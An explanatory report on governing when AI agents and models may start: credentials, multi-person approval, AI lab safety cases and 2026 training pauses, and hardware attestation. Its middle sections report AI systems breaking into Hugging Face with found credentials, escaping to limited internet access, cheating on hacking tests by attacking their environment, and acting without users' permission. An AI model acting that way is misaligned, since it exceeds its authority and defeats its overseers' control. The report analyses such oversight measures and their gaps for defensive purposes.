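Companies usually have a procedure for closing accounts when an employee leaves. Pankit Desai of the security company Sequretek explains in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that they may have no such procedure for agents, which a developer can create in less than a minute without telling the people who manage accounts.

Suppose Priya set up an agent on her laptop to tidy the firm's records in an online accounting service every night. When she leaves the firm, Maya closes her company account. But the agent renews its access directly with the accounting service, using a refresh token saved on the laptop, and the service may receive no notice that she has left. The agent keeps starting itself each night. Priya's standing authorisation was valid when she gave it, but nobody at the firm now knows about it or would take responsibility for the results.

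A company can also retire an agent but leave its identity and credentials in place for someone else to exploit. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, lists this among the risks of AI agents. The group also lists "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities while its level of trust stays the same. For example, a software update may give email access to an agent that Maya approved to read the calendar. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever an agent's tools change.

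Good figures on forgotten agents are hard to obtain because a company can count only the agents it has a record of. A survey of companies would miss the unrecorded ones, which matter most.

The practical remedy is a list of agents that records each one's owner, purpose and end date. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends such an inventory in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. In the same article, Jim Sherlock of ProCircular recommends credentials that expire, so that agents do not run forever. The end date should apply to the agent's schedule and refresh token as well as its access tokens. Useful jobs will sometimes stop because their owners forget to renew them, but someone will notice a missing report sooner than an unwanted one.

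Registration also has to be quick. Surapani and colleagues warn that a burdensome process leads people to create agents outside it, where the company cannot see them.

### When the permission is valid but the start is wrong

Suppose Tom starts the invoice agent on the wrong client's file, and it emails 200 customers who have already paid. Every access check passed, correctly, because his token was genuine, his account had the right to start the agent, and the agent had the right to send email. A limit of 20 emails per run would have reduced the damage, but preventing the mistake would have required a person or another check to catch the error in a request that the rules allowed.

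A thief with Tom's credential passes the same checks. DPoP can make a copied token useless on another machine, because the thief would also need the secret key. DPoP doesn't help if the thief controls Tom's machine or manipulates the agent that holds the key. The thief can also be an AI agent. Biometric Update relays that OpenAI agents found and used working Hugging Face credentials in July 2026.

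Some companies keep credentials away from agents. The agent sends its requests through a proxy, a separate program that adds the credential. Thakker recommends this but warns that a proxy that adds credentials to any request will also add them to a hijacked agent's requests. The proxy therefore needs its own list of which services each agent may contact, though even a good list would have let Tom's 200 emails through.

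## Approval before a system is started

If the invoice agent had needed Maya's approval to start, she might have noticed that Tom had picked the wrong client's file. A second approver slows work down, so organisations usually require one only for starts that could do serious damage. The best-known rules of this kind are for nuclear weapons.

### The two-person rule and permissive action links

The US military's two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Each squadron has five launch centres, and a prompt launch requires commands from two of them.

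Requiring two people to act together guards against a single insider who is malicious, unwell or mistaken. It does little against people who have taken a nuclear weapon from its guards. In 1960, members of a congressional committee visiting NATO bases saw American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft guarded by a lone American sentry. Two years later, President Kennedy ordered *permissive action links* for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These are locks that prevent anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. The people who hold the weapon don't have the code, and later versions disable themselves after a few wrong guesses.

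A coded lock does not prevent unauthorised use if everyone knows the code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had for years kept the coded lock on its missiles set to eight zeros, because commanders worried more about delays to a real launch than about an unauthorised one. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a missile. American ballistic missile submarines had no coded locks of the kind known as permissive action links for most of the Cold War, partly because an attack might have cut them off from whoever held the codes.

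Neither safeguard tests whether an order is wise. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and the officers who carry it out check only that the order is genuine. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

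### Threshold approval and secret sharing

*Threshold approval* requires approval from at least *k* of *n* named people, such as any three of five directors. Unlike a rule that needs two particular people, it still works when one person cannot be reached.

The simplest way to require approval from several people is a server that counts approvals from separate accounts, but an administrator who controls the server can change the count or skip it. A stronger method splits a secret, such as the key that unlocks the system, among several people so that nobody can use it until enough of them combine their parts. Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979.

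Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. For a 3-of-5 rule, the person setting it up hides the secret in a parabola and gives each approver one point on it. Suppose the secret is 9. The dealer picks two other numbers at random, say 4 and 3, and forms

*f*(*x*) = 9 + 4*x* + 3*x*² (mod 17),

where "mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The secret is *f*(0). The five approvers receive *f*(1) = 16, *f*(2) = 12, *f*(3) = 14, *f*(4) = 5 and *f*(5) = 2.

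If the first three approvers agree to the start, they can recover the secret with a formula that holds for any parabola:

*f*(0) = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 48 − 36 + 14 = 26,

which leaves 9 after division by 17. Any other three approvers can do the same with different multipliers.

Two approvers cannot learn anything about the secret by combining their shares. The first two, for example, would know only that the secret is 12 + *f*(3), where *f*(3) could be any number from 0 to 16. Each value gives a different secret, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely. Real systems use a prime far larger than 17, so that nobody can guess the secret by trying every value.

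Whoever combines the shares of a secret learns all of it and could keep a copy for next time. Threshold signatures avoid this by having each approver compute part of a signature from their own share, so the full key never exists in one place. Neither method ensures that the approvers understand what they are approving.

Among the protections for unreleased weights, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption and multi-party approval, but it gives no number of approvers.

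### How much three of five helps

Suppose each approver has a 0.05 chance of being compromised, for instance by a thief who has their login, and a 0.9 chance of being available when needed. If the approvers are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are compromised is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

The multipliers 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four people out of five. If each person has a 0.9 chance of being available, the same calculation gives a 0.991 chance that at least three are available.

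| Rule | Chance that an intruder controls enough approvers | Chance that enough approvers are available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One approver | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.0025 | 0.81 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.0073 | 0.972 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0012 | 0.991 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.59 |

The 3-of-5 rule is about 43 times harder to abuse than a single-approver rule, and it fails for lack of approvers about a twelfth as often. Requiring all five approvers protects much better against intruders, but the group would be unable to act 40% of the time.

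These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose one event, such as a breach of the login system that all five use, compromises everyone at once with probability *c*. If each person's total risk stays at 0.05, the remaining individual risk is *p* = (0.05 − *c*)/(1 − *c*), and the chance of losing at least three approvers is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × [10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵].

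| Chance of the shared event | Chance that at least three are compromised | Improvement over one approver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0012 | 43 times |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 5 times |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 2 times |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | None |

A shared event with a probability of only one in a hundred removes most of the benefit. Adding approvers hardly helps then, because the chance of failure can never fall below *c*, the probability of the shared event. Giving the existing approvers different login systems, managers and sources of information would help more.

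Shared habits can also weaken a two-person rule. In 2014, the US Air Force found that dozens of launch officers at a Montana missile base had been involved in cheating on proficiency tests. The rule assumes that each officer will report the other's lapses, which is doubtful if both have the same lapse to hide.

### What AI developers require

Developers increasingly base approvals on a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. In a safety case for an agent, developers might argue that the agent cannot reach the internet, that monitoring would detect an attempt, and that tests support both claims. Approvers should look for the weakest of these claims.

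OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before the release of any model that reaches its "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the advisory group's leadership rotated in one-year terms. The board committee can delay a release over safety concerns, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

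The advisory group therefore has no veto under the framework. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines with a stricter arrangement for training, described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Before a frontier reinforcement-learning run, the training team would submit a safety case to several senior managers, such as a research leader or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each should be able to veto the run. One reviewer who spotted a problem could then stop the run, whereas under a 3-of-5 rule two such reviewers could be outvoted. If three reviewers each had an independent 70% chance of spotting a serious flaw, at least one would spot it about 97% of the time.

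By November, OpenAI had linked approval to the software that runs its models. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job involving agents must have an approved safety case. A central service called Control Room gives the job an ID, and the program serving the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If Control Room is unavailable, the model doesn't run. This is a much stronger control than a policy that researchers have to remember, but having an ID doesn't mean the safety case is sound.

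OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before it moves to outside customers. According to the post, these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but this wording leaves unclear when the group must be involved.

OpenAI has refused at least one planned release, that of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview about the model with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty about its own actions, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI had released the predecessor less than a month earlier, so it probably gave up less by refusing this release than it would have by cancelling an entirely new product.

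Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could go ahead, based on written reports about its capabilities and safeguards. Before acting on a decision to go ahead, they had to share it and the reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the rewrite dropped a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate.

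The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on safety cases. When a model reaches a listed level of dangerous capability, an internal governance body must judge the case adequate before general release. This version extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. That covers a gap in policies that deal only with release, because a model can do damage inside the company months before any customer uses it.

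In all three companies, the final approvers are insiders. Their procedures are more like a nuclear launch crew's than an outside inspector's, but unlike a launch crew, the approvers also write the order.

### OpenAI's pause and restart in 2026

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that score well. If the tasks involve tools, the model runs as an agent many thousands of times during training, so approving the training run means approving all of those activations.

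OpenAI had to reconsider these approvals in July 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was also finding that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) give most of the public account.

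| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| After the July break-in | OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one by one |
| Two weeks, exact dates not given | It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | It announced that Astra might be Critical and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
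| 18 August | It announced the two-week pause and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | It restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | It classified Astra as Critical |

OpenAI's pause in training probably began in July, though people often date it to August because the company announced it then. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause training.

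OpenAI made the restart conditional on several changes. Jobs that run code written by a model needed stronger isolation, and it had to take more than a single break-in to reach the internet or other internal networks. Monitoring had to cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. If the monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the job unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI also wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended, and planned to gather it from smaller runs.

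These conditions are fairly specific about security and much vaguer about the model's behaviour. OpenAI published no pass mark for the evidence of good behaviour. It published results from a test in which models faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so the zero is hard to interpret. With 100 tests, for example, a true rate as high as 3% could plausibly produce no attempts. The restarted run was also for future versions of Astra, which could behave differently.

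The announcements of 18 August and 1 September don't name who ordered the pause or approved the restart, and they don't mention the Safety Advisory Group. To explain the pause, Altman told TIME that the company's most powerful models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while improving faster than expected, according to the newsletter The Deep View. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, told reporters that people could not proceed with their jobs until the jobs met the requirements, however long that took (*OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Business Today). The framework gives the decision to OpenAI's leadership, so the leadership most likely made it, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone objected.

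Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay. OpenAI had already made the decision internally, and nothing public suggests that the government had a say in the restart.

The new controls failed on 20 September, 23 days after the restart, when a research model in training got limited internet access through a gap in its restrictions. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, but it also gives 1 October as the date training resumed, which fits an 11-day pause from 20 September much better.

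NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued for about two and a half hours amid confusion over whether it should stop. Under the August rule, staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes unless they could rule out a real problem. An approval procedure therefore needs to name who can withdraw approval as well as who can give it.

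### Approval by habit

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of the coding agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests may be harmless, so the figure doesn't show that users approve carelessly. The share of harmful requests they refuse would be more useful to know, and an organisation can estimate it by occasionally inserting a test request that a careful approver would reject but that does no harm if approved.

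Still, there are good reasons to suspect that people approve out of habit. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. Some of them had apparently stopped checking each step and were watching the work as a whole instead. That is reasonable for code changes they can undo, but less so for payments.

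People pay more attention to some warnings than to others. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that Chrome users clicked through about 70% of security certificate warnings, while Chrome and Firefox users clicked through fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. The certificate warnings were often false alarms, which may have taught users to ignore them.

Adding approvers can make approval less reliable if each relies on the others to check. In August 2007, US Air Force crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Several people were responsible for checking the missiles, but some skipped the check or did only part of it, and nobody noticed the warheads for about 36 hours.

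The most promising remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that confining the agent to a sandbox, an area where it can do little harm, reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. Someone who handled 100 requests a day would then have 16, and could spend about six times as long on each without spending more time overall.

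When there are fewer decisions, each one also covers more. Tom's agent could ask Maya once to approve a list of 20 customers and the wording of the email, instead of asking 20 times. She is more likely to spot the wrong client's name in a list than in the fifteenth identical pop-up, but if she misses it, all 20 emails go out.

### Plans that change after approval

Suppose Maya approves a customer list for an invoice agent, and Tom then adds 180 customers before the agent starts. If she had approved only "run the invoice agent", her approval would cover the longer list. The software should tie her approval to a fingerprint, such as a hash, of everything she saw, including the list, the wording, the agent's tools and the model version. Changing any of these would change the fingerprint and cancel the approval.

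A fingerprint cannot detect changes outside the plan, such as the discovery of a new weakness in the sandbox. OpenAI's governance framework partly addresses this by requiring the written justification for a model to include foreseeable conditions that might invalidate the justification. For its most capable models, the company also decides every six months whether to update its safety report.

Under the framework, OpenAI need not update the report if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This exception could matter more as releases speed up, because a company that releases models monthly could use it repeatedly while customers continue to use the older models.

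An approval can also expire, as a credential does, so that a plan cannot start based on what Maya knew months earlier. A shorter approval period means more requests, which leads people to approve by habit again, so it makes sense to set the period according to how much harm the agent could do and how quickly its circumstances change.

### Exceptions for urgent cases

Any approval rule will eventually delay something urgent, and people who expect this will want an exception. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes one in the Preparedness Framework, which lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the adjustment doesn't increase the overall risk. The condition is sensible, but OpenAI would have to judge whether it was met when a competitor's release had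 given it a reason to hurry.

Hospitals and computer departments often use a "break-glass" procedure, which lets one person act alone in an emergency and alerts others immediately. At the bookkeeping firm, Tom could start the agent without Maya if she was unreachable, but only for 20 emails. His permission would end at midnight, and a review would follow the next morning. If Tom used the emergency procedure every week, the firm would know that the ordinary one was too slow or that he was avoiding it.

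Exceptions to the approval requirement should be much narrower for starting a system than for stopping one. A mistaken stop usually loses some working time, so one person can reasonably be allowed to order a stop, even if starting the system requires three people.

### Approvers who need the launch to go ahead

A research leader whose promotion depends on a training run is a poor judge of whether it should start. OpenAI's September guidelines are intended to change this incentive by making the managers responsible for a run accountable for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. This should help with failures that are discovered quickly, but less with risks that appear only after the manager has received the bonus or left the company.

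Senior approvers' incentives are harder to change. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they had to decide whether to slow down. That August, OpenAI had paused training, while Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. By early September, Fortune (2026) was describing training pauses at both companies, but also a wish not to slow down so much that customers would leave for a competitor. These are shared risks in the calculation above, because a delay threatens every senior approver's interests at once.

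Separating the safety staff from the person raising the money may help a little. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on capital, supply chains and data centres. But those teams still work for a company whose leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations.

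Outside reviewers have less to lose from a delay. Singh reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October. The company had already strengthened those systems twice, so the reviewers evidently found problems it had missed.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for Apollo, which will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

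thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. A more important limit for approval is that the assessors report on safety without a vote on whether a run starts. Giving one of them a veto would make the approvers considerably more independent, but OpenAI would then have to let an outsider hold up a training run that its own managers had all agreed to.

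## Tying a model to approved hardware

OpenAI's requirement that every agent job have an approved ID applies only on OpenAI's own servers. Someone who copied the weights to another machine could start the model there without approval. A developer can guard against this by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to machines that prove they are approved, so that a copied file cannot be used on any other machine.

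### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose a developer rents servers from a cloud company. Its model would start in six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted file on the servers. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody can find it by trying them all.
2. A server starts up and measures its software, which means that it computes a hash of each program before running it.
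3. The chip signs an attestation, a report that contains the measurement. It signs with a private key unique to that chip, and the manufacturer vouches for the key with a certificate.
4. A key server, which the developer controls, checks the report against a policy that lists the approved software and possibly the approved chips.
5. If the report passes, the key server sends the decryption key in a form that only the machine behind the report can open.
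6. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, which the cloud company's staff and software cannot read. The model is then loaded and ready for requests.

The protected area is called a trusted execution environment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it as a processor feature that shields a running program from everything else on the same machine. *Confidential computing* is the industry's name for protecting data this way while a program uses it.

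To combine the hashes into one measurement, the server starts from a fixed value *m*₀ and computes, for each program in turn,

*m*ᵢ = *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁, *H*(programᵢ)),

where *H* is the hash function. Altering, removing or reordering any program changes the final value. If a technician at the cloud company adds a program that copies the weights, the measurement no longer matches the policy.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how a model's decryption key reaches the right machine. The protected environment creates a new pair of keys, keeps the private one and ties the public one to its attestation. The other party compares the measurement in the attestation with those of trusted software and verifies the manufacturer's signature. The encrypted model and its encrypted key go to the machine only after these checks succeed, and the machine uses its private key to unlock them.

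The attestation also needs a random number that the key server has just chosen, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a signed attestation that contains such a number and a hash of the weights. A regulator could use the hash to confirm that a company had run the approved version of a model.

### What an unapproved user lacks

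| Step | What a thief or unapproved operator lacks | What happens if someone defeats the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypted storage | The key | Anyone with the key can run every copy of that file, on any suitable machine |
| Measurement | Approved software that also leaks the weights | Altered software passes as approved and can copy the weights |
| Attestation | The signing key of a genuine chip | An ordinary computer can pose as an approved machine |
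| Policy check | A place on the approved list | The server sends the key to a machine that nobody responsible approved |
| Key release | The private key inside the protected environment | An eavesdropper on the network can read the decryption key |
| Protected memory | The ability to read it, even as the server's administrator | The weights leak unencrypted |

The policy check requires the consent of the people responsible. Even if the cloud company owns genuine chips and runs the right software, it cannot start the model unless the developer's policy covers its machines. Anyone who can edit the policy can approve a machine, so it makes sense to require several people to agree to each change, or to split the key among them.

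A policy that accepts any genuine chip is risky because a thief needs only one chip's signing key. If 10,000 chips qualify and each has an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of having its signing key stolen, the chance that at least one key is stolen is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 9.5%. If the policy accepts only 500 particular chips, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

Measurement records only the software that a machine loaded at launch, so it stays the same if an intruder later exploits a bug in an approved program. The developer also cannot take back a key it has released. Removing a machine from the policy prevents the model from starting there again, but a copy already in the machine's memory keeps running until someone stops it.

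### Devices without a key server

A phone or factory controller may have to start a model without an internet connection. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a design in which the processor derives the decryption key from a secret that only its protected area can read. A thief can easily get the encrypted file but not the key. The encryption also detects changes to the file, which stops an attacker from learning about the weights by tampering with them and seeing how the model answers. It doesn't stop someone from deleting or damaging the file.

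*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying licensed weights to a single device, so that the buyer cannot move them to another. The model could then start even during a key server outage. But if the device never contacts the developer, the developer cannot block later starts, and a buyer whose device breaks needs a new copy.

### Confidential computing in use

Cloud companies already sell the main components. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls NVIDIA's confidential computing platform the most mature one for AI. It is available on the H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, and on the newer Blackwell chips. Google Cloud offers H100 machines that combine it with Intel's equivalent for ordinary processors, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

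*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how Microsoft's Azure cloud runs language models in protected machines and publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. Outsiders can check a machine's attestation against that policy. The paper also reports that Anthropic has published a technical approach that additionally keeps users' prompts and the model's answers private.

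Large models are harder to tie to approved hardware because they need several chips, and the machine's owner controls the network between them. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested this on NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell chip. Attestation let a customer verify the processor and the GPUs, but it did not cover the program that manages the network or the routes that program had set. For the largest models, a key server therefore has to release the key without verifying that part of the machine.

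Sources also disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, state that the weights stay encrypted there. Yin and Wang, citing a separate study of the chip's architecture, state that access controls protect this memory without encrypting it. Either method can keep out the cloud company's software, but only encryption would protect the weights from someone who read the memory hardware directly.

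### The cost in speed

A developer is more likely to accept this protection if it adds little overhead. Both papers compared the same Blackwell machines with the protection on and off.

| Task | Chip | Speed lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix arithmetic alone | B300 | 0.2% |
| Answering requests on one GPU, tuned software | B200 | Under 1% |
| Answering requests on four GPUs, tuned software | B200 | About 1.5% |
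| Answering requests on eight GPUs, tuned software | B200 | About 3% |
| Answering requests with vLLM | B300 | 13% to 27% |
| Answering requests with badly configured software | B200 | 30% to 40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10% to 13% |

The arithmetic is nearly as fast as before. The delay comes from communication, because the main processor and the GPU must encrypt what they send each other. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a small test program that sent 181 commands per token-generating step, each step took 2.4 times as long. When the program bundled them into one command, each step took 4% longer.

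If protection reduces a chip's output by 3%, a company that needs the output of 100 unprotected chips must run about 103 protected ones, and if the loss is 30%, it must run 143. At current chip prices, the larger loss would be a strong reason to leave the protection off. Most of the loss seems fixable in software, though. On the B300, changing one vLLM setting recovered 57% of the loss in one type of test.

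Protection can also delay a model's start. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in 287 seconds with the default loading program and in 8.4 seconds with one designed for protected machines. The faster loader leaves an operator less time to notice an unexpected start.

These figures come from employees of two companies in the business, Confidential.ai and Phala, although Phala's results are unflattering. Many of the B300 figures come from single runs. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection withstands an attack, and their measurements exclude attestation time.

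### From RAND's security levels to current practice

In May 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional but opportunistic attackers, and level 3 crime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. RAND recommended confidential computing as one of the main defences.

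Developers took up parts of this. OpenAI wrote the same month that future GPUs should keep weights encrypted until they are loaded on the chip. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weight files are so large, this limit is a sensible second defence against theft, but Anthropic did not claim the new measures would stop the most capable states.

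Two years after RAND's report, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still listed confidential computing as work to be done and ranked it fourth in importance. The agenda calls for protecting a request along its whole path, from the encrypted prompt to the encrypted answer, and for narrow output channels that make it harder to smuggle weights out. None of the developers' statements establishes that their leading models run only on machines that have passed attestation.

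### Chips that need a licence

Encryption ties one model to approved chips, whereas a licensed chip would need someone's permission to run any model. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed "operating licenses" for AI chips, which would not run without a valid one, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

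Such a licence could be a short message with the chip's identity and an expiry date, signed by the licensing body. The chip would check the signature and the date before accepting work. Shortly before expiry, the owner would request a new licence, and the licensing body could ask for an attestation first. If the licensing body refused, the chip would stop when the old licence expired. The chip would need a clock or counter that its owner can't turn back, because otherwise the owner could keep using the same licence indefinitely.

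With 30-day licences, a chip that is refused renewal may run for up to 30 more days. Shorter licences reduce this, but an outage of the licensing service then stops more chips that did nothing wrong. Suppose the service fails for three days and the chips' renewal dates are evenly spread:

| Length of licence | Longest run after refusal | Chips stopped, if they renew at expiry | Chips stopped, if they renew halfway through |
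| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 30 days | 10% | None |
| 7 days | 7 days | 43% | None |
| 4 days | 4 days | 75% | 50% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 100% | 100% |

A chip that renews its seven-day licence halfway through always has at least three and a half days left, so early renewal keeps it running through the outage. The drawback is that a chip refused renewal can also keep running for at least that long. Even one day is far too slow in an emergency, so a licence is better suited to enforcing a long-term decision about who may have computing power.

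The best length depends on how the two harms compare. Suppose chips renew only at expiry, each licence lasts *L* days, and the service has λ outages a year of *D* days each, where *D* is no longer than *L*. A chip whose licence ends *t* days into an outage loses *D* − *t* days of work. Averaged over all chips, that is *D*²/(2*L*) days per outage. A refused chip runs for *L*/2 unwanted days on average. If the licensing body refuses a share ρ of chips each year, and an unwanted day does *h* times as much harm as a lost day of ordinary work, the yearly harm per chip is

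ρ*hL*/2 + λ*D*²/(2*L*),

which is smallest when *L* = *D*√(λ/(ρ*h*)).

With one three-day outage a year, one chip in 1,000 refused and *h* = 100, the best licence length is about nine and a half days. With *h* = 1,000, it is three days. Nobody can measure *h* well, but the formula shows that a more reliable service makes shorter licences practical. If outages last half as long, the best licence is also half as long.

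CNAS found that versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also wanted the countries with access to cutting-edge AI chips to coordinate so that every such chip has the mechanism.

### What Sentry and Fleet Intelligence control

NVIDIA sells two products that resemble parts of such a scheme. One is Sentry, announced on 28 September 2026, which controls agents rather than chips or weights. NVIDIA (2026) presents it as half of its Open Agent Safety Platform. The other half, OpenShell, is free software that runs agents in sandboxes on the main processor, while Sentry runs on the BlueField-4, a separate networking device with its own processors.

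According to NVIDIA's press release, Sentry inspects an agent's requests and the responses to them, verifies the agent's identity and enforces rules about which data and services it may use. If an agent tries to leave its boundaries, Sentry is meant to quarantine and stop it within milliseconds. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) explains that in one of NVIDIA's server designs, the BlueField-4 sits on the path between the agent and its model. There, it could block a request before the model began to compute, which would prevent an activation.

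But NVIDIA describes no role for Sentry in decrypting weights or licensing chips, and a copy of the model would run as usual on a server without Sentry. At launch, Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* found few details on how the containment works. The claim about milliseconds comes from NVIDIA itself.

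The second product, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US export-control audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it. A licensing body would need similar proof of which chip a renewal request came from. The announcement describes no way to stop a chip, so a customer who failed a check would have to answer to NVIDIA or the government, but the chip would keep running.

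### Objections to controls in hardware

Physical tampering is the main technical objection. In October 2025, the academic project TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys, including, in some cases, attestation keys, from fully updated Intel and AMD processors. A developer can respond by releasing its key only to named machines in guarded buildings. This safeguard is much weaker for licensed chips, because the building's owner may want to avoid the licence.

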